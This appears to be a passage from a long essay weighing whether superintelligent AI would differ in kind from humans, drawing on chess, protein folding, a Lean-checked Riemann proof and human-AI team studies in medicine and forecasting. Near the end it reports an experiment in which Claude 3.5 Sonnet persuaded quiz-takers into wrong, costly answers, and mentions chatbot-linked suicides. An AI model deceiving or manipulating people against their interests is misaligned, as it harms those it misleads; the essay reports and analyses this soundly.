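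This is a good reply to anyone who thinks superintelligence requires a single scale, but it doesn't show that the gap between superintelligence and us would be like the gap between us and chimpanzees. Deutsch and Egan would say that humans crossed a threshold when they became able to state and criticise explanations, and that such a threshold can be crossed only once. As far as anyone can tell, chimpanzees don't use explanations at all, so their failure to understand ours is different from a student's difficulty with quantum mechanics. Also, if superintelligence is to us as we are to chimpanzees, some animal should stand in the same relation to chimpanzees, and it isn't obvious which one.

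Still, one jump is very little evidence about whether there will be another. Before humans existed, an observer could have argued just as well that chimpanzees had passed the last important threshold, because they could make tools and learn from one another.

A better test is who can learn from whom. We know a fair amount about what chimpanzees can't learn because people have spent decades trying to teach them. No mind far more intelligent than ours has ever tried to teach us, but we can now run something close to that experiment by studying what people learn from programs that play board games better than any human.

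### Does a better mind reduce to a faster one?

*Superintelligence 5* compares Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence to a baker baking cakes faster, baking more of them or baking better ones. It then suggests that the first two forms are nearly the same. One very fast mind could do a group's tasks one after another, so it should manage almost anything a comparable group could. Groups benefit from having members with different approaches, but a single fast mind could try different approaches at different times.

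Katja Grace, who wrote that summary for a reading group she led, asked whether the third form, quality superintelligence, might also reduce to speed and be nothing more than a radically faster human. She was responding to a note in which Bostrom writes that an average person with unlimited scrap paper and time could carry out any computation that a superintelligence could, so by this formal standard they are equals. He adds that somebody with an IQ of 85 could learn to do it, and perhaps even a gifted and docile chimpanzee, but that such a person presumably couldn't develop general relativity.

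One member of the group answered that speed and quality improve performance differently. A computer that is twice as fast finishes every task in half the time, while a better method may make one task easy and leave most others as they were. The member's example was a problem about cutting networks in two, which is like dividing 100 party guests between two rooms to separate as many quarrelling pairs as possible. There are about 6 × 10²⁹ ways to divide them, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need more than a thousand times the age of the universe. Suppose the host will settle for separating at least 85% as many pairs as the best division does. Tossing a coin for each guest separates only half the pairs on average. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a fast method that guarantees about 87.8% of the best result, which took this version of the problem from hopeless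 to easy without faster computers.

Others in the discussion thought the line between speed and quality was blurred. A better method can sort a million names 50,000 times as fast as a simple one, and from outside this looks the same as a faster computer. Speed can also improve quality, because a faster laboratory can repeat an experiment until its errors average out.

The best answer distinguished carrying out a procedure from choosing one. A monkey given a universal computer of unlimited speed may know that it wants bananas, but it doesn't know what program would get them. A person would do better with the same machine but would still often be stuck. Bostrom's person with the scrap paper is in the same position, because the proof that people can run any program assumes that someone has supplied the program.

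Speed could solve this problem too if there were a reliable way to check the answers, since a fast enough person could try every program in turn. Somebody looking for a mathematical proof, for example, could run the exhaustive search that Gödel described. For problems of this kind quality does reduce to speed, but the search would take an impossible amount of computation. By Lloyd's estimate, the whole universe couldn't yet have gone through every text of a hundred characters. Where nobody can check the answers, speed doesn't help even in principle, because a person who wrote every possible essay on free will wouldn't know which was the best.

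Bostrom expects the problems that need quality superintelligence to have many interdependent parts and no steps that can be verified separately. He suggests that philosophy may be an example, and that our most celebrated philosophers may be barely able to do it, like dogs walking on their hind legs. Progress in philosophy may also be slow because some of its questions are confused and have no answer.

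### Relating more than four things at once

The most concrete reason to think that some ideas are closed to us comes from experiments on working memory. Psychologists describe a relation by the number of slots it has. *Intelligence IS Cognitive Flexibility* gives the example of "larger than", which has two slots that a person might fill with a mountain and a molehill. Speed has three, for velocity, distance and time. According to *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric*, most two-year-olds can relate two things at once and most five-year-olds three, while the limit for young adults is four in a single decision. Miller's figure of about seven is higher because it counts the items people can remember for a short time, which is easier than using them together.

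To measure this limit, experimenters need problems that people can't solve in parts. *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration* describes one such task, in which students interpret graphs about people buying cakes. The simplest graph might show that customers prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones. A harder one might show that this preference is stronger for chocolate cake than for carrot cake, and a still harder one that this difference between flavours is larger when the cakes have icing. A student who looks at only two of the variables will get the last graph wrong, because each variable's effect depends on the others.

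Towell argues that a notebook can't remove this limit. A researcher could write down 500 variables and look up any of them, but could still think about only a few at a time. There are about 2.6 billion ways to choose four variables from 500. Examining one group of four every second, without sleep, would take more than 80 years and would still miss every pattern that shows up only in five or more variables. Towell concludes that we can't see such patterns.

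That conclusion is too strong. Suppose ten switches control a lamp that is on whenever an odd number of them are up. Knowing the positions of any nine switches doesn't help predict whether the lamp is on, so the pattern exists only in all ten together. Yet a child can understand the rule and apply it to a thousand switches by going along the row and remembering only whether the number of up switches so far is odd or even. People can also discover the rule by noticing that flipping any one switch always changes the lamp.

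### When chunking works and when it fails

The lamp example is easy because one word can stand for a long row of switches. Psychologists call this chunking, and it greatly increases how much people can handle. *PowerPoint® Presentation Flaws and Failures* reports the psychologist Nelson Cowan's estimate that people can hold about four units in mind, and adds that each unit can contain four more. Three levels of such grouping would organise 64 items and ten levels more than a million, although the person would attend to only a few at any moment.

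While people use a chunk, they temporarily lose access to the relations inside it. *Planning Following Stroke* explains this drawback using the work of the psychologist Graeme Halford and colleagues. A driver who reads the speedometer has reduced distance, time and speed to the position of one needle, which is enough for obeying the speed limit. But to work out how the speed would change if the same journey took twice as long, the driver has to consider distance and time again.

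So chunking works when the rest of the problem depends only on a summary of each chunk. An engineer can design a steam engine using the temperature and pressure of the steam, because the paths of individual molecules make no difference to the pistons. Chunking fails when details inside one chunk keep affecting details inside the others. Examining one chunk's details then requires examining another's, and soon a person has more than four things to relate at once.

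Towell thinks protein folding is a problem of this sort. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and its shape depends on how amino acids all along the chain pull on one another. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take just three positions, there would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. Biologists tried for decades to predict the shapes with supercomputers before AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, learned to do it. Towell says AlphaFold succeeded by relating thousands of amino acids at once, and that no human can follow its reasoning.

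AlphaFold does something people can't do in their heads, but it probably doesn't understand anything we don't. It predicts protein shapes, and by Deutsch's standard a prediction isn't an explanation. People knew the forces involved long before the program existed, and a biologist who sees the finished shape can often explain why the oily parts of the chain are on the inside. AlphaFold might have learned a huge number of small regularities with no simpler idea behind them, in which case we are missing a lot of detail rather than a deep truth. Or it might contain a few powerful concepts that biologists could learn if someone managed to extract them.

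A rule beyond human understanding would have to be neither too simple nor too random. The rule for the lamp fits in a sentence. A list of a million coin tosses, like most of LeCun's visual tasks, has no pattern to understand. Some rules between these extremes have no short statement and don't divide into parts that make sense separately, but a mind with a large enough working memory could use them. People struggle with surprisingly short rules. Bostrom cites the psychologist Jacob Feldman, who found that the difficulty of learning a category is proportional to the length of the shortest logical formula for it, and that formulas with only three or four terms are already very hard.

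Rules like this must exist, since anyone could invent one by writing a thousand arbitrary clauses that all refer to one another. Failing to grasp such a rule would be no great loss, but we don't know whether any important truth about the world has this form. Scientific laws have mostly turned out to be short, but this is weak evidence against it, because short laws are the ones we would have been able to find.

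### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Researchers have used chess to test whether people can learn ideas that a machine discovered. AlphaZero, another Google DeepMind program, reached a superhuman level by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's neural network for concepts that human players lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

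They first searched the network's internal numbers for patterns that went with a plan of several moves. They kept a pattern only if it contained information absent from human games and another AI system could learn it from examples. They then picked chess positions that illustrated each concept particularly well and used them as puzzles.

One of the four grandmasters was rated between 2600 and 2700 and the other three between 2700 and 2800, which puts them among the best players in the world. Each grandmaster first tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with the moves AlphaZero calculated, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

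All four grandmasters improved. The paper reports percentages, from which I calculated the number of puzzles solved. Three grandmasters had 12 puzzles at each stage, and their scores rose from zero to five, from four to seven and from three to five. The fourth had 16 at each stage and went from six to seven. Together they solved 13 out of 52 before the lesson and 24 out of 52 after it.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square where Black will naturally chase it away with a pawn. The bishop then retreats to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it. This apparently wasteful detour draws the pawn forward, which weakens the position of Black's king. In one variation, that weakness makes it worthwhile for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later. The grandmaster had missed the idea, but called it clever after seeing the calculation. The same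 player found AlphaZero's plan in two of four new puzzles for the same concept, having found it in none before.

Humans seem able to understand this idea, since it takes only a few sentences to explain. Schut and colleagues suspect that people miss such moves because they learn rules of thumb, such as controlling the centre and getting the king to safety early, and then don't consider plans that break them. AlphaZero never learned these rules. If they are right, humans and AlphaZero differ here in their habits, which people can change with practice.

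All four players in this small experiment had the lesson, so part of the improvement may have come from easier puzzles in the last stage or from getting used to the format. The scores may also understate what the players learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose a different one. The lesson doesn't seem to have conveyed at least one concept, which involved using extra space on the board instead of winning back lost material. A grandmaster who had found the right move in an early puzzle chose a wrong one in the final stage.

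A more serious problem for the general question is how the researchers chose the concepts. They discarded any that another AI system couldn't learn, so they may have discarded the ones people would find hardest. The study shows that people can learn some superhuman ideas after seeing just four examples of each, but it can't show that they can learn every idea in AlphaZero.

Something similar happened in Go. AlphaGo's 37th move in one game of its match against Lee Sedol completely surprised Lee and the commentators, and Schut and colleagues mention that people still discuss it as an example of knowledge only a machine had. Professionals later studied with Go programs and adopted some of the moves the programs often played, including an early invasion of the corner that teachers used to discourage. This shows that people can use what the programs found. It is weaker evidence that they understand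 it, because a player can memorise an opening without knowing why it works. Better evidence of understanding would come from how players handle later positions that nobody had prepared with a computer.

### A proof of 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all zeros of a certain type of the zeta function, which is closely linked to how prime numbers are distributed, lie on one line. The hypothesis implies that the error in the standard formula for estimating the number of primes below a given number never grows much faster than the square root of that number. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below one trillion, whose square root is one million, and the formula is off by only about 38,000.

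Alpöge's proof had no written version that people could read. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that it consisted of 175,187 files in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The files had about 17 million lines, which would take more than 46 years to read at 1,000 lines a day. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge admitted that he didn't yet understand all the arguments.

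The next day the organisations behind Lean certified that the proof was correct. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran separate checks, including one with an independently written checking program, and found no errors. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, points out that such checks establish that the code proves the hypothesis but don't explain the proof. For a few days, then, mathematicians knew from a complete proof that the hypothesis was true, but none of them could fully explain why.

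This looked a lot like what believers in a difference in kind had predicted. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic used Claude to produce two shorter versions. One has about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original, and the imaginary reader could finish it in eleven weeks. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge had by then acknowledged that the original code contained a lot of unnecessary material. He had also said that a written version would take more than 250,000 pages, but later explained that he was joking.

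So the 46 years of reading were mostly due to how untidy the first version was. A proof can be long because its argument is deep, or because nobody has cleaned up the search that produced it.

The other version has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be more readable. It is four times as long as the compact one, which shows that the shortest proof isn't necessarily the easiest to understand. A good explanation repeats itself, names intermediate results and takes steps small enough for the reader, so it may need more lines than a computer would, provided it also breaks the argument into good chunks.

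Mathematicians began to look for those chunks at once. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and summarises it in three stages. The first stage proves that certain sums over the primes never rise much above the square root of x throughout long stretches of numbers, such as from a million to a billion, and that such stretches occur arbitrarily far out. The second rules out zeros to the right of Riemann's line, because such a zero would push the sums above this limit. The third uses a mirror symmetry of the zeta function to rule out zeros to the left.

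An educated reader can follow this outline, and specialists already understood the second and third stages well. Nearly all of the difficulty is in the first. According to the Czech news report *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* (Root.cz), one of that stage's central ideas is to construct mathematical objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large. A simple case shows why these properties conflict. A whole number divisible by a million must be either zero or at least a million in size, so showing that it is smaller than a million proves that it is zero. The actual construction is far more complicated, and Torres quotes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

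The outline is a chunk in the psychologists' sense, and it doesn't show what a mathematician would need to use the idea elsewhere. Rubinstein has been trying to spell this out. The first draft of his explanation, written with the help of three AI systems, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. It reduces the crucial estimate to thirteen statements in classical language but doesn't yet prove any of them outright. Root.cz mentions two other accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, which also relied heavily on AI and have not been fully checked by any independent human reviewer.

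An AI's explanation of a proof needs checking because it can be wrong even when the Lean proof is correct. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, which found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written one. Similarly, a student could thoroughly learn an AI's explanation of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and still not know why the proof works.

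Mathematicians had already met proofs too large for a person to survey. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map by having a computer check well over a thousand cases. Others later reduced the number of cases to 633, but nobody has found a proof short enough to check comfortably by hand. People understand why checking the cases is enough, but there are too many for them to take in, which is a limit of quantity rather than kind.

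The Riemann proof could turn out to be similar, or it could contain an idea that people will eventually teach in a graduate course. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes a March interview in which Terence Tao said that mathematicians prize such problems because they expect the solution to require a new type of mathematics or an unknown connection between two areas. Rubinstein describes a surprising connection between the primes and elliptic curves, a family of curves that number theorists have long studied. People have absorbed discoveries of this sort before, although often over many years.

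To support the strict claim, the proof would have to contain something that specialists still could not explain after removing the clutter and spending years on what was left. A few weeks is far too short a time to tell. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to a wider family of functions, subject to three assumptions taken from other work. If the extension holds up, it will show that the method can be separated from the original 17 million lines. It would be stronger evidence of human understanding if a mathematician working without AI used the method to prove something new.

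## Whether people with tools can keep up

Rubinstein wrote his first explanation of Claude's proof with the help of three AI systems. Some writers think people will always be able to use machines in this way to deal with cleverer ones. If the people who use a machine also gain all its advantages, the machine could be far ahead of an unaided person without ever getting far ahead of humanity.

Deutsch makes the strongest claim of this kind, that people can match any faster mind by using the technology it runs on. He told Patel that our speed and memory can be "augmented to the level of any other entity that is in the universe". Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain so easily, but put off discussing the question.

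Deutsch's argument does not distinguish between using a fast computer to do a task and using it to think faster. If a computer takes a minute to design a bridge that would have taken an engineer a year, she gets the design a year sooner, but she thinks no faster than before. To speed up her thinking, somebody would have to run her mind on the computer, or connect the computer to her brain so closely that it took over part of her thought. Nobody knows how to do either. Deutsch only needs it to be possible in principle, since his claim is about what people could ever understand, but that does not show that people will keep up with the machines of the next few years.

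François Chollet's claim is more practical. Towell quotes him as saying that the advantages machines have in speed, working memory and recall are "mostly things humans can also access through externalized cognitive tools". This is most convincing for recall, since a phone can search more text than anyone could memorise, and least convincing for working memory, which notes do little to expand. For speed, the claim is somewhere in between. A spreadsheet recalculates a budget instantly, but its user takes as long to decide whether the budget is wise as people did before spreadsheets.

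The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will beat trained forecasters. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they go further, and see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. They think human intelligence is special because people can use tools and "subsume other intelligences into our own". *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, objects that their claim about AI and its users is true by construction, because any improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the people using it. It adds that AI systems can use tools too.

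The objection is largely right, but the claim isn't quite true by construction. A person who copies the AI's answer every time will be as accurate as the AI, but keeps up only by relying on it. If the person sometimes overrules the AI, they could do better or worse than it, and only experiments can show which.

### Engelbart's brick and Otto's notebook

The idea of raising human intelligence with computers is about as old as the idea of an intelligence explosion. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart published *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a research programme to help people understand and solve complex problems. He treated a person's language, tools, methods and training as one system, so that a better tool could make new methods possible. To show how much depends on tools, he tied a pencil to a brick and tried writing with it. He suggested that our civilisation might have developed quite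 differently if every pencil had been that heavy. His laboratory later invented the computer mouse, and in 1968 he demonstrated linked documents and editing on a shared screen.

Engelbart wanted people to understand more by using tools. A word processor lets a writer move paragraphs, but she still has to judge which order is better. Someone who asks an AI system for a finished report may get a better one than they would have written, but understand it less.

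In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that tools can count as part of the mind. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, just as another person would recall it. They argue that a process that would count as thinking if it happened in the head should also count when part of it happens outside. Because Otto always has the notebook with him and trusts what it says, they conclude that he already believed the museum was at that address before he looked it up.

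An AI system fits this account less well than Otto's notebook does. Otto wrote the entries himself and accepted them at the time, whereas someone who asks an AI a new question gets an answer they have never considered. Clark and Chalmers weren't sure whether this earlier acceptance was necessary. But even without that requirement, if a person and an AI form a single mind and the AI does nearly all the work, we could just as well say that the AI has extended its mind with a person.

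### Tools, delegation and implants

People can operate a tool, direct an AI system or change their brains, and each helps in a different way. An engineer who operates a calculator makes every decision that needs judgement. She chooses what to multiply, and will probably notice if the calculated weight of a footbridge is far too high.

An engineer who directs an AI system sets a goal and leaves most of the steps to the system. She can get far more done this way but can examine only a little of the work. Suppose the system writes 75 words a second, or about 6.5 million a day. If she reads 250 words a minute for eight hours, she will read 120,000 words, less than 2% of the day's output. With a thousand copies running, she will read about one word in 54,000. If the copies have to wait until she has read everything, her reading speed will limit how fast the work can go, as Amdahl's law predicts.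 In practice she will read summaries, probably also written by an AI.

Changing the brain might avoid this problem, but implants have mostly restored lost abilities. In 2023, researchers at Stanford reported that an implant let a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly produce 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. Bostrom doubts that a faster connection to a computer would do much for a healthy person, because the eyes already send the brain about ten million bits a second and the hard part is making sense of that data.

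An implant that did some of the thinking would help more. But if it did 999 of every 1,000 steps, the combined mind might match any machine, though it isn't obvious that the human would be keeping up. Deutsch wouldn't find this troubling, because he counts AGIs as people anyway. On his view, whoever has the better hardware is ahead only until everyone else gets it too. That assumes its owners will share it and that the others can afford it.

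### When the person only approves

An AI can find an idea that a person can still judge. KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) describes a hospital patient with a blood clot in the lungs who improved at first and then got worse. The medical team suspected the medication wasn't working. The AI picked out the patient's history of lupus, a disease that can inflame the heart, and was right. A doctor who hadn't thought of lupus could see at once why it would explain the symptoms and order a test for it.

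At the other extreme, a person approves answers without being able to tell good ones from bad. One way to measure the person's contribution is to replace the person and the AI in turn. If the results hardly change with a different person but change a lot with a different AI, the AI is doing most of the thinking. Another way is to plant mistakes in the AI's answers and count how many the person catches. Someone who catches none doesn't make the answers more accurate, but they may still be useful because they can choose the goals, refuse to go ahead and take responsibility.

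Towell thinks better tools only move the problem. If we can't follow an AI's reasoning, we can ask another AI to check it, but then we need a reason to trust the checker. The chain has to end in something a person understands. In mathematics, it can end in the core of Lean, which checks the proofs and is small enough for an expert to study. Mathematicians could therefore be confident in a proof of 17 million lines that nobody had read. But this works because the rules of proof are exact, and there is no equivalent of Lean for treatment plans or foreign policy.

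Without a reliable checker, a person who reviews an AI's answers will correct some mistakes and spoil some right answers. If the AI is wrong in a fraction e of cases, and the reviewer corrects a fraction c of its mistakes and spoils a fraction a of its right answers, the team beats the AI alone only if

c × e > a × (1 − e)

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of an AI's mistakes and spoils one in 20 of its right answers. If the AI is wrong in 200 cases out of 1,000, she corrects 100 mistakes and spoils 40 right answers, so the team gets 60 more cases right than the AI alone. If a new version is wrong in only 50 cases, she corrects 25 mistakes and spoils about 48 right answers, so the team does worse than the AI alone, even though her skill hasn't changed. To be useful again, she would have to correct a larger share of the mistakes or spoil a smaller share of the right answers.

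### How the human edge in chess faded

Chess has already gone through this change. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the international master David Levy made a bet in 1968 that he could stay ahead of every chess computer for the next decade, and he was right. In 1996 he predicted that Garry Kasparov would beat IBM's Deep Blue 6–0. Kasparov won 4–2, then lost the 1997 rematch.

The next year Kasparov introduced a form of chess in which both players could consult a computer. He drew a match 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 at rapid chess without computers a month earlier. The computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov attributed their win to a better process for deciding which computer to trust and which positions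 to examine further.

Kasparov maintained until at least 2017 that a human and a computer together would beat the strongest computer. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the human had become useless by about 2013. The exact date is debatable, but the human's contribution has clearly declined. In correspondence chess, players may consult programs and have days to consider a move, and nearly all games at the highest level now end in draws.

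Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in chess a person can hardly do better than defer to the computer. They attribute this to speed. A player who examined one position a second for five days without sleep would examine 432,000, and a program that examines a million a second would need less than half a second to do the same. In many other tasks, they think luck limits how well anyone can do, and people are already close to that limit.

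*AI is Not Normal Technology* responds with the example of protein structure prediction, where accuracy had stalled at around 40% before AlphaFold reached about 90%. This is a good counterexample to the idea that AI beats people only where they are slow. The research groups that reached 40% already used computers, so people with tools had been well short of the limit. But people built AlphaFold, and biologists now use it. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore count the 90% as an achievement of people with AI, which again makes their claim very hard to refute.

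### When teams do worse than the AI alone

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that each measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. On average, the teams did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of people or AI alone. Teams tended to gain when the people were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. We would expect this from the formula, though people can also fail to use an AI's advice for other reasons.

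These experiments used systems that are now old, and some later experiments in medicine had different results. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, write that evidence consistently shows hybrids outperforming either humans or machines alone. Zöller and colleagues (2025) supported this by pooling diagnoses from physicians and language models on more than 2,000 written cases. The mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only physicians or only models, because physicians and models made different mistakes. But a formula combined the answers, and a physician who has to decide when to believe an AI has a harder task.

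Goh and colleagues tested that position in two randomised trials. In the first, from 2024, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so many of the physicians who had it apparently disregarded good advice. In the second trial, physicians decided how to manage patients' care. They scored about 41% with GPT-4 and 34% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 42%.

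A newer model, OpenAI's o1-preview, then outscored both the physicians and their tool on the same management cases. In an early version of a study by Brodeur and colleagues, it scored more than 80% by itself. Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* reports on the published version, which also covers 76 real cases from a Boston emergency department. Using the notes from a patient's first assessment, o1-preview gave the right diagnosis or one very close to it 67% of the time, while two experienced doctors did so 55% and 50% of the time. The model and the doctors saw only text, and neither doctor had an AI to consult. Raj Manrai, one of the researchers, told KIOS that the findings don't support replacing doctors.

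Untrained people can get even less from a good system. In a British experiment by Bean and colleagues (2025), 1,298 people read descriptions of medical problems and had to say what might be wrong and where to seek help. The language models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when researchers gave them the full descriptions. People using the same models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people who used a search engine or any other method they chose. The people using the models often left out important details or didn't follow a correct suggestion. A better model could ask for the missing details, so this gap may shrink.

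### Microsoft's diagnosis study

The largest gap between AI and physicians with ordinary tools comes from a Microsoft study published in *Science* in October 2026. Each case begins with a few sentences about a patient. The physician or AI asks questions and orders tests, and a language model with the full case file supplies the answers. Another model grades the final diagnosis. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the most likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches costs and one checks for consistency.

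IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Microsoft's MAI-DxO was right 83.2% of the time and generalist physicians 36.1%. On 325 emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%.

The physicians in the study scored well below MAI-DxO, but none of them used it, so the study doesn't show how well they could have done with its help. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that the physicians worked individually with reference materials, and that the comparison left out the specialists and teams who usually handle such complex cases.

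An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), was even stricter about tools. Its 21 physicians, who had a median of 12 years' experience, could not use search engines or language models, partly because the original cases are online and a search might have turned up the answer. They averaged 19.9%, and the best of them got 41%. Reference materials may explain part of the rise to 36.1% in the published study, but the earlier physicians saw only the 56 most recent cases, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Nori and colleagues ask whether it is fair to compare an AI with one physician, since no single doctor could master such a range of diseases and a hospital would use a team.

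The study also shows that AI systems benefit from better methods, just as people do. One patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. A language model working on its own wrongly identified antibiotics as the cause of the symptoms and ordered a brain scan and other tests, costing $3,431 in total. When the same model played the panel, it considered poisons a patient could find in a hospital and asked about hand sanitiser. The patient admitted drinking it, and the panel got the diagnosis right for $795.

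Weaker systems gained most from the panel. According to UA.News, the panel raised Gemini 2.5 Flash from 46.4% to nearly 69% on the hard cases, but added only about four points to GPT-5's 78.9%. Gemini with the panel still scored about ten points less than GPT-5 without it. This suggests that a good tool may not be enough for people to catch up, even though they too have the most to gain from one.

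All this was a simulation. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* points out that the exchanges were in writing, that the system could make up plausible test results when a file lacked them, and that nobody measured whether patients got better. Clinicians who reviewed 71 of the emergency cases corrected 13 of the reference diagnoses, so the others may contain mistakes too.

Trials with real patients have begun, but they mostly compare doctors against AI or have doctors supervise it. Microsoft plans to compare MAI-DxO's recommendations with physicians' decisions for consenting patients at a Boston hospital. Inc. Russia reports that in a Google study published in *The Lancet*, doctors watched live while the company's system AMIE dealt with patients at urgent-care visits. To learn whether physicians with the best AI do better than that AI alone, researchers would have to test both on the same patients.

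### Forecasting after two years of rapid progress

Recent forecasting results test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans. Researchers usually measure forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

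When the benchmark ForecastBench began in 2024, superforecasters scored 0.096 and members of the public about 0.121 (lower is better), according to *Foresight Arena* (2026). The best language models scored 0.136, or 0.122 when they could see human forecasters' predictions. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites later figures from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark. Models had by then overtaken the median member of the public and were about 20% behind superforecasters. The institute projected from the trend that models would match superforecasters by the middle of 2027.

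Some AI systems may already forecast as well as people with tools. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system whose accuracy on ForecastBench was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, measured by the median of about eight of their forecasts per question. The paper also calls the benchmark relatively easy. On harder questions from busy prediction markets, the system did worse than the market price, which reflects human forecasts, but a combination of the two did better than either alone.

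On the other side, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (September 2026) says that larger models and extra training had narrowed the gap with superforecasters but not closed it. The studies it cites for this are from 2025 and predate the latest models. It also warns that a model tested on past events may have seen the outcomes during training, and that telling it to forget them doesn't make it predict as if it had never seen them.

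*AI is Not Normal Technology* says that events are already falsifying Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. This is premature, because the paper's figures show models ahead of the public but behind trained forecasters. Even matching superforecasters wouldn't refute the prediction, since they ruled out only a meaningful lead. But models have moved steadily towards the level of the best humans, and that trend is hardly evidence that they will stop at that level.

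How far AI can outperform human forecasters depends on how much of the humans' error is avoidable. If an event has a 70% chance, a perfect forecaster who says 70% will still average a squared error of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Someone who says 60% adds the square of the 0.1 mistake, 0.01, and averages 0.22. If the unavoidable error on ForecastBench questions averages 0.09, superforecasters, who score 0.096, are almost perfect, and no AI can do much better. If it averages 0.05, nearly half of their score is avoidable error. Nobody knows the unavoidable error, so Narayanan and Kapoor's view that humans are near the minimum is still a guess.

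AI can help people forecast. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues in which AI assistants made people's forecasts 23% more accurate without making them more alike. One assistant was meant to give poor advice, by being overconfident and ignoring how often similar events had happened before, and it also helped. So the benefit may have come partly from simply discussing the question. As in medicine, evidence that people do better with AI is not evidence that they add anything to what the AI could do alone.

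### Persuading people to act against their interests

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They emphasise self-interest because participants in many experiments only have to say whether they believe something, which requires no sacrifice. In others, participants are asked to make a small sacrifice, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without any persuasion.

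*AI is Not Normal Technology* cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans in most one-to-one debates when it had personal information about its opponent. This counts against any claim that people are the best persuaders, but Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies because the debaters only had to change their opinions.

*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) describes a better test. People took an online quiz that paid them for correct answers, while either a human or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for an answer that might be right or wrong. The human persuaders could earn a bonus if they succeeded. Claude persuaded people more often than the humans did, whether the answer was right or wrong, and the people it led to wrong answers lost money as a result. They acted against their own interests,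 but only because they had been deceived, and the sums were small. The human persuaders weren't professionals, and the quiz didn't test people using AI to persuade.

The reply also mentions suicides linked to chatbots, and a man who set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II after long conversations with one. These cases suggest that conversations with AI can contribute to very serious acts, but we can't tell from them whether a trained human would have been more or less persuasive. The prediction looks weak for small stakes, and nobody could ethically test it for large ones.

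### Capability without power

Narayanan and Kapoor think such contests matter less than they seem to. They divide intelligence into capability and power (the ability to change one's environment), and think power is what matters. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes them using this distinction to argue that superintelligent AI wouldn't make human labour superfluous. They expect a growing share of people's work to consist of controlling AI. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish says the disagreement is about whether more capable systems automatically become more powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor think that depends on institutions, incentives and regulation. Their later restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, describes a long chain of causes between an increase in capability and its effects on society.

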